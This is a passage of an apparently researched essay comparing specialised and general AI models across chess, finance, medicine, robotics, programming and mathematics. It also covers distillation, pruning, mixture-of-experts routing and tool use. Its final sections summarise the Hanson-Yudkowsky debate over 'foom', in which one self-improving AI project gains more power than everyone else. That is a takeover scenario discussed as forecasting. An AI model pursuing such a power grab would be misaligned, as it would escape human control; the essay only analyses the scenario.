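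Chess also shows that a better general model can be worse at a particular task. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which OpenAI released in September 2023, is rated 1643 on chessbenchllm. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026 and far more capable at almost everything else, is rated no higher than 523 at any setting.

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) avoids the problem of separate rating pools by testing models and people on the same set of 100 positions. Each has a single best move, as determined by Stockfish, a specialist chess engine. Epoch generated the positions itself, so no model could have memorised the answers. When it published the test in December 2025, every leading model found the best move in fewer than 40% of the positions. Five human players each tried a sample of 20. The two best, rated 2400 and 2035, got 75% right, and the other three got between 40% and 50%. The samples were somewhat harder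 than the full set, so if anything these scores understate the human advantage at that time.

Neural networks can be good at chess. AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained only on games against itself, beat the Stockfish of its day. Language models also improve with chess training. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a general model with 8 billion parameters on chess, and it played nearly as well as much larger general models. It was still far weaker than an engine, but the result suggests that general models are weak at chess partly because their developers have not tried very hard to make them strong.

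The rating lists also show how far a specialist's skill extends. In Fischer random chess, the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order, so memorised openings are of little use. Stockfish 18 led CCRL's February 2026 list for this variant, with 4103 points. But its programmers had already added support for the variant, so the engine did not adapt to the new rules by itself.

Protein structure prediction is the other standard example of a specialist's success, and Goldfeder and colleagues rely on it. The task is to predict the three-dimensional shape that a chain of amino acids folds into. Every two years, entrants to a contest called CASP predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. In the 2020 contest, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory methods.

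AlphaFold beat only other specialised programs, since general language models did not take part. The result shows that a specialist could do the task, but gives little evidence of how a general model would do with the same training. AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 known structures, which biologists had collected in a public database over decades. A company could add those structures to a general model's training data, but it has little reason to when the model can run AlphaFold as a tool.

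### Finance and law

In finance, a specialist model has beaten general models at a task much less like a game. Investment analysts spend much of their day deciding which documents are worth reading. The hedge fund Bridgewater tried to automate this with Thinking Machines Lab, which sells a model fine-tuning service. Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, published on 30 June 2026, compares the resulting model with general models on six such tasks. It measures how often each model gave a document the same label as the firm's investors did.

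With a prompt that only stated the task, versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT averaged about 50%. Instructions written by the firm's experts raised this to the mid-70s. One change that helped was offering three labels instead of two, so that an article about a small company's stock market launch could be labelled relevant but uninteresting. After that, automatic methods of improving the prompts brought no further gain. The best general model, which Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* identifies as GPT-5.5, reached 78.2%.

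The specialist started as Qwen3-235B, a Chinese general model whose weights anyone can download. The firm first bought labels from non-experts, but many of the labels were wrong. It therefore trained a model on them, found the documents where the model's answers still differed from the labels, and sent only those documents to its investors. After further training on the corrected labels, the specialist's answers differed from the investors' on 15.3% of the test documents, compared with 21.8% for the best general model, or about 30% fewer errors. The specialist also cost 13.8 times less to run.

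The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that the numbers come from an internal evaluation. Both companies had an interest in the outcome, since Thinking Machines sells the service used to train the winning model and Bridgewater wants to be known for judgement that others cannot buy. The test documents were separate from the training documents, which is good practice, but the same firm labelled both.

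The comparison was also uneven because the specialist learned from a large number of the investors' decisions, which only the firm had, while the general models got only written instructions. Even a brilliant new analyst would probably disagree with colleagues about which articles were interesting until they had time to learn the firm's taste. The result shows that examples can convey judgements that experts struggle to put into words, not that general models are worse at finance.

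This may be why the specialist did better than BloombergGPT, the financial model that fell behind GPT-4. Most of BloombergGPT's financial text came from the web, where developers of general models could find similar material but not the private opinions of one firm's investors. Bridgewater also observed that newer general models were hardly improving at its tasks. GPT-5.4 cost 43% more than GPT-5.2 and was only slightly more accurate.

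A specialist without private data may lose its lead quickly. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor report that the legal technology company Harvey fine-tuned another Chinese model, Kimi 2.6, on legal work in early 2026. Harvey and its partner, Fireworks AI, had the model attempt tasks from a legal benchmark and trained it on only its correct answers. Its performance rose by almost 40%, which put it level with the leading general models at one eleventh of the cost. But Anthropic had released a new version of its Opus model a few days before the results came out, and that model took back the lead, although Harvey's specialist was still much cheaper.

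Bridgewater (2026) has since reported results on turning questions in ordinary English into database queries, a task that does not depend on private judgement. The firm fine-tuned a model on training data that experts had checked for errors. On a test that experts had also checked, the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5, two of the strongest general models at the time. In a separate experiment, Qwen3-235B did 12% to 16% better on three other tests when trained on the corrected data than when trained on the original. Developers of general models could obtain similar data, so this lead may not last as long as the one in document sorting.

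### Robots

*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), by a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, compares specialised and general robot policies, the programs that turn what a robot sees into movements. The same group built both kinds. The test was BEHAVIOR 2026, a set of 100 simulated household tasks such as cooking hot dogs and installing a modem. Each system tried every task ten times.

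*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that one policy trained on all 100 tasks completed 272 of 1,000 attempts (27.2%), while a bank of policies, each trained on a subset of the tasks, completed 406 (40.6%). With so many attempts, this gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The bank succeeded at least once on 80 tasks, compared with 70 for the shared policy.

But specialisation is only one possible explanation. The shared policy had one set of weights, while the bank used 25 on the first 50 tasks, where it led by 37.4% to 25.6%. The team also chose the policy and settings for each task based on how they had done in earlier trials. Picking the best policy for each task would help even a bank of equally general policies, because each would happen to be better at some tasks than others. The paper acknowledges that its figures combine these effects, and that nobody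 has yet compared the two designs with equal numbers of parameters and equal computing budgets.

The specialists also benefited a lot from broad training, which fits the argument about scarce data. In a separate experiment on 12 of the tasks, a policy that started from a general model of images and text completed 13% of its attempts, while one that started from weights already trained on the robot movements of all 100 tasks completed 40%.

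A general model has done surprisingly well at controlling robots without training for the particular tasks. On RoboDojo, a test with 42 tasks, GPT-6 Astra ranked above all 40 publicly available robot policies in the comparison, though it still had trouble with precise and fast movements. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* mentions this result in its introduction, although the result hardly helps the case for specialised policies. RoboDojo and BEHAVIOR differ too much to compare directly, because BEHAVIOR's tasks can take several minutes and involve the robot's whole body. GPT-6 Astra was also not in the BEHAVIOR comparison.

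### Medicine

The most heated dispute of 2026 was about medicine. OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI answer doctors' questions by searching medical literature and having a language model write a reply. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports that three general models, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did better than both products on 1,000 items. The items came from two public tests: MedQA, which measures medical knowledge, and HealthBench, which scores answers to realistic health conversations.

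Nature Medicine published a revised version with newer general models in June 2026, and the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) shows why it needed revising. OpenAI had created HealthBench, an OpenAI model did all the grading, and another OpenAI model scored highest. Because both tests were public, general models might have seen the answers during training. One reviewer added that such tests partly measure how new a model is, which favours the companies that release models most often.

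Vishwanath and colleagues responded by replacing the single grader with a panel of models from three companies and adding a better test. They took 100 questions that clinicians at their hospital, NYU Langone, had asked an AI system during ordinary work. Twelve American physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three physicians rated each answer.

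| System | Type | Mean rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | General search summary | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | Clinical | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | Clinical | 3.17 |

All twelve physicians ranked the three general models above the two clinical tools. The systems did not differ significantly in how often they produced harmful or invented content. OpenEvidence trailed partly because of its clarity rating, which averaged only 2.84. If its overall score is the plain average of the four ratings, the other three averaged about 3.37. MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi told Spichak (*Generalist Versus Specialist*, 2026) that a holistic ranking would favour general models because they write more fluently. She and another outside expert still found the ranking the most convincing part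 of the study.

The questions may also have favoured the general models. They came from conversations with a version of GPT, and doctors probably ask a chatbot different questions than they would look up in a reference work. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a medical research centre, uses OpenEvidence to look up drug doses and a general model for second opinions on difficult cases. A sample of drug-dose questions might have produced a different ranking.

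OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. The company said that the researchers had asked to use OpenEvidence in a competing product of their own, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Eric Oermann, who led the work, said that he and his colleagues stood by their results and had disclosed their interests as required. A later preprint found OpenEvidence ahead of the general models, but the company had helped to develop the study's data collection and had paid the physicians who rated the answers. A specialised medical model also led the best general one by a very narrow margin on NOHARM, a test of clinical safety.

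On this evidence, general models are at least competitive with the leading clinical products on open-ended questions. The evidence does not show that medical specialisation is useless, because nobody outside the companies can test the language model in either clinical product separately from the search system and instructions around it. The researchers also had to use the clinical products through a web page, while they sent their questions to the general models directly. Nobody has shown that either kind of system improves patient outcomes.

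### Specialists and generalists from the same base model

*Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (Marjanović, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Copenhagen and the chip company NVIDIA, comes closer to the researcher's question. The paper is mainly about how to choose models for a team, but it also examines whether a model sold as a specialist is better in its field. It uses three models that all started from Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's general model with 8 billion parameters. One was Meta's own general version, and other developers had fine-tuned the other two, one for physics and one for chemistry.

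The general version did better in every scientific field that Marjanović and colleagues tested, and its lead was especially clear in physics and chemistry. Each specialist answered some questions that the general version got wrong, but these were spread fairly evenly across all the fields instead of clustering in the specialist's own field. The pattern was similar when they compared the specialists with general models from other families.

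The models were the same size and had a common starting point, so size does not explain the result, but differences in training might. Meta spent a great deal on turning its base model into a good general assistant, while smaller teams with smaller budgets made the specialists. Poor fine-tuning can damage a model's ability to reason about any subject. The result also rests on a handful of small models and on questions that require reasoning more than recall. It is a good reason to distrust labels such as "chemistry model", but it does not show that careful specialisation fails, since the financial model gained a great deal from it.

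### Programming and mathematics

OpenAI tested a specialist programming model and its general successor on the same contest. The company's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the specialist, o1-ioi, which OpenAI made by training its general model o1 further on programming for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. The model produced thousands of candidate programs for each problem, and a strategy written by hand by engineers grouped those that behaved alike and chose 50 to submit.

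Under contest rules, o1-ioi scored 213 points, about the middle of the human field. With 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI then gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model without o1-ioi's hand-written strategy, and it scored 396 with 50 submissions per problem. During training, o3 had learned on its own to write a slow but simple program and use it to check the answers of a faster one.

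OpenAI made both models, so it had no competitor to discredit, although it earns its money from general models. The comparison does not control for date, since o3 was a generation newer. o3 also had much more training, a good deal of it on programming, and a version tuned for the contest might have scored higher still. In practice, the specialist's advantage lasted for less time than it took to develop the next general model.

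In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Their score of 28 out of 42 points would have won a silver medal. Both were strict specialists, since AlphaProof worked only in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and AlphaGeometry 2 did only geometry. People had to translate the problems for them by hand, and one solution took three days.

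A year later, an experimental general model from OpenAI and a version of Google's Gemini each scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both read the problems in ordinary English and finished within the students' time limit, two sessions of four and a half hours each. Google had given its model extra training on mathematical solutions and some advice on olympiad problems, so it was not a pure generalist. In 2026, general models proved theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades.

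### Which specialists stay ahead

The cases only partly support the expectation that specialists will keep their lead on closed tasks, which have fixed rules and a clear measure of success, when data or simulated practice is plentiful. One might expect this because a system can practise one thing almost without limit under those conditions.

| Task | Who was ahead | Closed, with plentiful practice? | Main weakness of the comparison |
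| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Specialist | Yes | Separate rating pools |
| Protein structures | Specialist | Mostly | No general model took part |
| Sorting financial documents | Specialist | No | Only the specialist learned from the firm's labels |
| Household robots in BEHAVIOR | Specialists | Yes, in simulation | More weights, and a choice of policy for each task |
| Robot tasks in RoboDojo | Generalist | Partly | Covers publicly available policies only |
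| Doctors' questions | Generalist | No | Unequal access, and questions first put to a chatbot |
| Physics and chemistry questions | Generalist | Partly | A few small models |
| Programming contest | Generalist | Yes | The generalist was newer |
| Olympiad mathematics | Generalist | Yes | The generalists were newer |

Programming contests and formal mathematics have rules about as fixed as those of chess. A computer can check each answer, so a model can practise on as many problems as its developers can collect or generate. Yet general models overtook the specialists in both, but the specialist won at document sorting, which has no fixed rules.

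A better explanation may be that automatic checking helps whoever uses it, and the developers of general models have used it heavily in programming and mathematics. They had reason to, because customers pay for code and practice at proofs may improve reasoning elsewhere. Hardly anyone pays for a chatbot that plays chess at grandmaster level. On this view, specialists stay ahead where the developers of general models lack either the data, as with the hedge fund's labels, or a reason to train on it, as with chess and protein folding.

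Chess also fits a different explanation. An engine examines millions of positions a second, whereas a language model has to write out its analysis word by word, and perhaps no amount of training would make up for that. A large company could test the two explanations by training a general model on chess as intensively as it trains on code. If the model still lost badly to Stockfish, the obstacle would be the kind of computation that chess requires.

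If specialised models lead because the developers of general models have lacked the data or the motive to match them, many of those leads are temporary. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor note that the large AI companies now hire professionals to put specialised expertise into their training data. That could reduce an advantage based on knowledge that every good lawyer has, but it would do much less to reduce one based on what a single firm's investors think.

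### Cost and speed

Specialists have a steadier advantage in price. The O'Reilly essay lists several small models that match or beat much larger ones at one job, including a 4-billion-parameter model that outperformed Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some information-search tests. Another, with only 258 million parameters, converts PDFs to text, so a company doesn't have to feed hundred-page documents into an expensive general model.

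A specialist that is cheaper to run saves money overall only if there is enough work for it. Suppose, for illustration, that fine-tuning a model costs $200,000, leaving out the experts' time, which may be the largest expense. If the result is 13.8 times cheaper to run than a general model, as the financial one was, it saves about 93% of the running costs. The company then breaks even once the specialist has done work that would have cost about $216,000 with the general model. A large bank might reach that point within weeks, while a small firm might never reach it. If a new general model makes the specialist obsolete after six months, the company has only those six months to recover the money.

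General models are getting cheaper too. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, costs $1.13 per game on chessbenchllm at its medium setting and has a rating of 2037. Gemini 4 Carbon, released nine months later, costs less than a third as much at the same setting and is probably stronger. A specialist's price advantage shrinks with each such release unless its makers also move to a newer, cheaper base model.

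Large general models are too slow for some jobs, however good their answers are. In the BEHAVIOR experiments, the robot carried out 30 commands a second and needed a new set roughly every second. A model that takes ten seconds to reply cannot steer an arm that is already moving. The Shanghai team therefore used a compact policy for continuous control and a larger general model to decide what to do when something went wrong.

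## Building specialists from generalists, and generalists from specialists

Most of the systems compared so far mix general and specialised AI, so the choice between one general system and many specialised ones is often a false one. Bridgewater's document sorter began as a general model, and many general models contain parts called experts or learned some of their skills from specialist models.

Suppose someone shows a chatbot a chess position and asks for the best move. The user sees a move in every case, but the chess skill could be in any of three places. The language model could answer directly, using whatever chess it picked up in training. It could pass the position to a part that its developers trained on chess. Or it could call an engine such as Stockfish and report the engine's choice.

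### From a general model to a narrow one

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights but not its size. A developer can make a model better at chess by training it further on positions paired with good moves. The model still answers directly, but it chooses better moves. It is now a specialist but not a narrow system, like the language model fine-tuned for law.

In *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026) call fine-tuning a weaker way to restrict a model than training it from scratch on one subject. Their own model, which has 37.5 million parameters, is narrow because it was trained only on calculations of how beams bend under load.

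Distillation trains a small model, the student, to copy the outputs of a large one, the teacher. The teacher supplies a probability for every possible answer, which is more informative than a single answer. In some position it might give a knight move 60%, a bishop move 35% and everything else 5%. The student then learns that the bishop move was a serious candidate, which a record of the move played would not show. Training reduces the gap between the two models, usually measured as

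gap = Σ q(v) × log(q(v) / p(v))

where q(v) is the teacher's probability for answer v and p(v) is the student's. The gap is zero when they agree on everything. If all the examples are chess positions, the student has no occasion to learn the teacher's other skills.

Pruning removes parts of a trained network. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, use a simple version. They switch off each neuron (a unit that combines its inputs into a single number), one at a time, and measure how much the error on the chosen task changes. Then they delete the neurons that had the least effect and train what remains on the task to repair the damage. Testing every neuron would take too long in large models, so there they estimate each neuron's effect from the slope of the error.

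### Narrow skills that need broad training

Training a small network on just the one task from the start can fail, even though it may seem simpler. Michaud and colleagues constructed a task where this happens. A network receives 64 bits (zeros and ones) and must determine whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Four extra bits act as switches, each standing for its own group of four positions. The task is simple with one switch on, because only that group counts, but with all four on the network must handle 16 positions at once.

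A network that tracks 15 of the 16 positions gets half the answers right, no more than if it tracked none, so training has little to build on. Of 40 networks trained on the 16-position task alone, none learned it within two billion examples. When training also included the four simple tasks, 27 of 40 learned the full task, most of them within about 200 million examples, only a fifth of which were of the full task.

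The likely explanation is that the simple tasks teach useful intermediate steps. A network that already computes whether each group is odd or even only has to combine four answers. Networks with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) learned the full task more often than networks with one (27 cases against 19), and much faster. This is consistent with the explanation, since the second layer can combine the first layer's results.

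Michaud and colleagues describe the task as contrived and point out that self-driving cars do not need to train on a broad collection of text. AlphaZero also learned chess from chess alone. Playing against itself may have supplied the easier steps, because its early opponents were as weak as it was. Broad training seems to matter most when data on the narrow task leave out those steps. Explaining a chess move to a beginner probably benefits from broad training, because it takes ordinary language, which records of games do not contain.

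### Skills that are hard to cut out

The alternative is to train broadly and then remove what is not wanted. Michaud and colleagues tried this on networks that had learned two unrelated odd-or-even skills, pruning them to keep one and remove the other. Even when they pruned as much as they could without losing the wanted skill, a little more training often brought back some of the unwanted one. The two skills shared neurons, and the amount of sharing varied a great deal between networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

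A penalty that pushes all of a neuron's weights towards zero together worked better. After further training on the wanted skill with this penalty, the networks could be pruned harder, and the unwanted skill did not come back at any level of pruning.

Pruning also did well on more natural tasks. In one test, the goal was to recognise handwritten even digits with 97% accuracy, starting from a network with two layers of 1,200 neurons that could recognise all ten digits. Pruning reached this target with less data than distillation or training from scratch, neither of which could reach it consistently with fewer than 25 neurons. In another test, Michaud and colleagues pruned a Llama model with a billion parameters to predict Python code. For a given size and error, pruning needed far less data than the other two methods. As with the multilingual models, the comparison leaves out the original training.

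After the repair training, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting those that mattered least for Python. If the model had kept its Python skill in a distinct set of neurons, random deletion should have done more harm. Michaud and colleagues did not measure what else the pruned language models could still do, so these smaller models may not have become narrow.

How far this approach can go is still unknown. If a general model consists of many separate mechanisms, each for its own task, developers should in principle be able to extract one without weakening it. If it instead relies mostly on a single method in every field, which Michaud and colleagues also consider possible, it could be hard to make a narrow system as strong as the general one.

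### Merging specialists into one model

Distillation can also combine several specialists into one general model. DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese AI company, made its V4 models this way. It trained separate copies of a base model for fields such as mathematics, programming and following instructions, first on good examples from each field and then by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores well. A single student model then generated its own answers, and training moved its word probabilities towards those of the specialist teachers. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) puts the number of teachers at more than ten and describes similar methods at other laboratories.

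This is worth doing only if the specialists are better in their own fields, and the physics and chemistry models that Marjanović and colleagues tested were not. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) reports more encouraging results for five specialists built from one base model for work such as answering science questions and reading documents. Each was the best of the five in its own field.

*Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the specialists' advantage remains when they are combined into one model. The starting point was a general model that averaged 70.10 points across six fields. Six specialists made from it, each tested in its own field, averaged 73.67. A single model distilled from all six scored 73.57, keeping 97% of the gain, and beat the visual perception specialist in that field. Merging the specialists' weights directly, without further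 training, takes less compute, but the best version kept only 42% of the gain.

The gain was under four points to begin with, and four of the six fields were tested only on the company's private benchmarks. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a programming model made in a similar way, says that merging inevitably reduces performance slightly. It attributes the loss to limited capacity and interference between fields, the same problems that affected the multilingual models.

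A general model that absorbed a chess specialist like this would choose its moves directly, because the specialist's skill would now be in the general model's own weights.

### Are the "experts" inside large models specialists?

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of small networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, runs only the few with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs:

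output = Σ g_i × E_i(x)

where x is the model's current representation of the token, E_i(x) is what expert i makes of it, and g_i is the weight the router gives that expert, which is zero for experts it did not choose. The larger version of DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them, about 3%, for any one token. A broad model can therefore have a great deal of capacity without the running costs that would normally come with it.

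In the first few layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed rule assigns experts to each token based only on which token it is. If "bishop" is one token, the same experts process it in a chess book and in a history of the Church. So although the name "expert" suggests that a chess question goes to a chess expert, the rule in these layers doesn't assign experts by subject. If it did, the chatbot would have a chess-trained part without anyone planning one.

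*DBES* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested five large models for specialisation, using nine sets of questions from fields such as mathematics, medicine, law and programming. It recorded which experts each model used in each field and calculated a domain isolation score, which is 1 minus the average similarity to the other fields. A score of 0 means all fields use the experts in the same proportions, and 1 means they share none. If a model used experts A and B equally for mathematics, and B and C equally for law, the similarity would be 0.5 and so would the isolation.

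| Model | Experts per layer | Experts used per token | Domain isolation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 (three versions) | 128 | 8 | 0.37 to 0.64 |
| GLM-4.6 | 160 | 8 | 0.26 to 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 256 | 8 | 0.22 to 0.40 |

The experts are partly specialised, more so in Qwen3 than in the other models, but every field shares many of its experts with other fields. The relationship between isolation and accuracy varied from field to field, so more isolation does not reliably mean better answers. Wang, Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned a Qwen3 model on medical and legal text while steering it towards the experts most specialised in those fields. Accuracy in those fields rose from 66% to 94.48%. They report this as a 42.8% absolute gain, but it is about 28 percentage points, and the additional text may account for much of it.

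Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, examined one of the same Qwen3 models, along with two others, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that a "standing committee" of two to five experts per layer dominated in every subject, with up to 70.5% of the router's total weight. In one model, disabling the committee in any one of the layers they highlight cut the share of correct answers from 39% to 12% or less. They did not systematically disable other experts for comparison, so some of that drop might come from losing any busy expert.

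The two studies measured different things. Wang, Xu and colleagues mostly looked at the last token of multiple-choice questions, which is probably worded much the same for every subject. That would make the experts look less specialised than they are. Wang, Lu and colleagues followed every token the models generated, in tasks as different as writing programs and answering legal questions, so some of the isolation they found may reflect the form of the answer rather than its subject.

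Other work suggests that experts' specialities are stranger than either study assumed. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, collected texts in which a given expert was most active, used a language model to describe the expert's function, and tested the description on new texts. Many experts had narrow, precise functions. One closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics, and another responds to the names of Iranian provinces and counties.

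In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked at single neurons within the experts. For each field, they picked the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most. Two samples of text from the same field shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different fields shared 15% to 24%. Chance would give about 6%. Most of these neurons belonged to experts that also served other fields, so a model can have neurons that specialise in medicine without having an expert that does.

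This is slightly at odds with the Python experiment, in which it hardly mattered which neurons were deleted. But that model had no separate experts, and the repair training may have restored what random deletion destroyed.

Developers can make the experts more separable if they train for it. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) required all the tokens in a document to use the same limited pool of experts. Documents usually stick to one subject, so experts that were useful for the same subject ended up together, without anyone labelling the subjects. When only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a field were kept, performance fell by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 10 for an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. With all its experts, the model did about as well as the ordinary one, though slightly worse on several tests. The model had 14 billion parameters, which is small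 by current standards, so how much performance this training would sacrifice in larger models is unknown. The result suggests that skills are mixed across experts in ordinary models partly because of how developers train them.

### Adding a chess-trained part

A developer can build a dedicated chess component into a general model. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) joined the chess network Leela to a small general language model. Leela plays at a nearly superhuman level even without searching ahead, but it cannot produce sentences. The language model had little or no training in chess. At first the researchers left both unchanged and trained only new connections that let the language model use Leela's internal representation of the board as input. The training questions first covered where the pieces stood, then what would be under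 attack several moves later.

The language model then learned to write explanations from examples written by GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger general model. It still recommended poor and even illegal moves, although it was connected to a far better player. Over seven further rounds, it analysed the positions after its own candidate moves, combined the analyses into a better explanation, and trained on the result, with Stockfish checking the moves. Its rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the 2730 of a typical grandmaster on the same scale. GPT-5.6 Sol, answering directly, was rated 2071, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 2201.

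Most of this system's chess knowledge came from Leela, and its ability to use language came from the general model. To play well, the combined system also needed a lot of training in how to use Leela's knowledge, and that training would not carry over to another game.

### Routing between separate models

A company can also keep its models separate and use a router to send chess questions to a chess model and the rest to others. The system is general even if some of its models are narrow. Its performance depends on the router, and routing mistakes can easily cancel a specialist's modest advantage.

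Suppose a general model gets 60% of questions right in every field. A specialist gets 65% in its own field, which accounts for half the questions, and 30% elsewhere. A perfect router would raise the average to 62.5%. If the router sends one question in seven to the wrong model, the average falls back to 60%, because each mistake outside the specialist's field lowers the chance of a right answer by 30 points, while each correct choice within it raises that chance by only five.

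Marjanović and colleagues tested real systems of this kind on hard science questions, with a pool of 23 models. Their router grouped similar questions and sent each new one to the model that had done best on its group. Larger sets of models would have answered more questions correctly if the router had always chosen the right model, but in practice adding models nearly always lowered the score, often below that of the best single model in the set. The strongest models also tended to get the same questions right, so the router had less to gain from choosing between them.

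Chess should be an easier case for routing, because engines play far better than language models and a chess position is easy to recognise. Only a very bad router would lose that advantage. Routing science questions among models of similar strength is much less promising.

### Calling an engine as a tool

A general model can use a chess engine without any change to the weights of either. It has to recognise that the question is about chess, write the position in a notation the engine accepts, and send it to the engine. The engine can return an estimated chance of winning for every legal move at a given search depth, as Stockfish did for Liu and colleagues. The general model then picks the move with the highest chance and states it in a sentence.

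Here, Stockfish supplies all the skill at choosing moves, but the result still depends on the language model, which supplies all the generality. If the model puts a rook on the wrong square when it copies out the position, Stockfish will return an excellent move for the wrong position. If the user is playing a variant in which the first player to lose all their pieces wins, an engine set up for ordinary chess will give terrible advice, and only the language model could notice.

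Tools are also much easier to remove than skills in the weights. If a developer disconnects the engine, the chatbot goes back to choosing moves by itself. Adding a tool can be just as quick, so a threat model has to cover the programs a general model can call as well as the model itself.

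## Many specialised services or one general agent

A chatbot that calls a chess engine is a general system with a narrow part. Companies could extend this arrangement to all kinds of work, with a specialised system for each task and a way to pass work between them. They could also build one system that learns all the tasks. Researchers have argued since 2008 about which is more likely, and some of their forecasts are now old enough to check.

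### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded an AI safety research institute, debated the question on their shared blog in 2008 and in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects both exchanges. They agreed that AI would matter enormously but disagreed about the likelihood of "foom", a sudden leap in which one AI project goes from having almost no power to having more than everyone else. Hanson put the chance below 1%, and Yudkowsky above 10%.

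Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools all help improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood early that computer tools could be used to build better ones, and his skilled team tried to do so. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that a few big ideas are rarely enough, because a useful tool also needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

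Yudkowsky understood Hanson to predict many AIs, each competent in its own field, that would trade knowledge and skills and improve together. The first of Yudkowsky's two objections was that human skills come from many mental abilities working together. He thought an AI that could do biology research but not learn any other job would be as odd as an economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. He made an exception for chess, because Deep Blue won in a way quite unlike human thinking.

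Yudkowsky's second objection was that AIs would find it hard to trade thoughts and improvements. If two AIs each see an apple, each forms its own concept of it and builds further thoughts on that concept. Even if they run the same program, they cannot simply copy each other's thoughts. He expected the problem to be worse between AIs of different designs, so improvements would mostly stay with the AI that made them.

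He also expected those improvements to compound. The ability y of most technologies grows because people work on them, at a speed that has little to do with y. An AI that improves itself gets faster at improving as it becomes more able. In the simplest case,

dy/dt = m × y

where m is a constant. This gives exponential growth, like that of an investment whose owner reinvests the interest. But exponential growth alone doesn't put one system far ahead. If two AIs both improve by 10% a month, and one starts out twice as able as the other, it remains exactly twice as able. The leader pulls away only if the percentage also rises with ability, for example if

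dy/dt = y²

with time measured in years. An AI that starts at 2 then reaches 10 in about five months, while one that starts at 1 has only reached 1.7. Hanson replied that feedback of this kind has to overcome opposing effects such as diminishing returns, and that a real foom would need it to be much stronger than they are. Trade would also keep the AIs closer together, since those behind could buy the leader's improvements.

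### How the debate looks now

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) compares the two men's predictions with what had happened by then and finds Hanson's somewhat more accurate. Yudkowsky was right to doubt Cyc, a project whose staff entered facts about the world into a database by hand. Hanson had thought it promising, but language models learned far more from ordinary text. Hanson was right that computing power would be essential. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps even a 1996 one, but later progress in AI depended on rapidly growing amounts of hardware.

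Sharing between AIs also looks more like Hanson's forecast. Most developers settled on the transformer, so an improvement to it helps with speech, images and text. Several readers disputed this, pointing out that companies usually train new models from scratch, and that merging two models by averaging their weights generally works only if both started from the same model.

But a model can also learn from another model's answers, even if the two have nothing in common internally. In 2023, hobbyists were already improving small models by training them on text written by GPT-4. Yudkowsky's two AIs could likewise share what they know about the apple by describing it in English. This method loses some of what each model knows, but it is cheap and works between different designs.

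His argument about toasters has held up better. General models trained on text from almost every field have overtaken specialised systems at proving theorems and writing software. AlphaFold is a partial counterexample, although it does one step of a biologist's work and could not do the whole job. Hanson's argument about small insights has held up too, because thousands of people contributed to the methods, chips and data behind these general models. The two arguments are compatible, since a system can be general even if no single team could have produced it.

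### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, gave a more detailed account of a future with many systems. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), his report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, called it Comprehensive AI Services. An AI service performs a bounded task, such as translating a book, and delivers a bounded result using limited time and resources.

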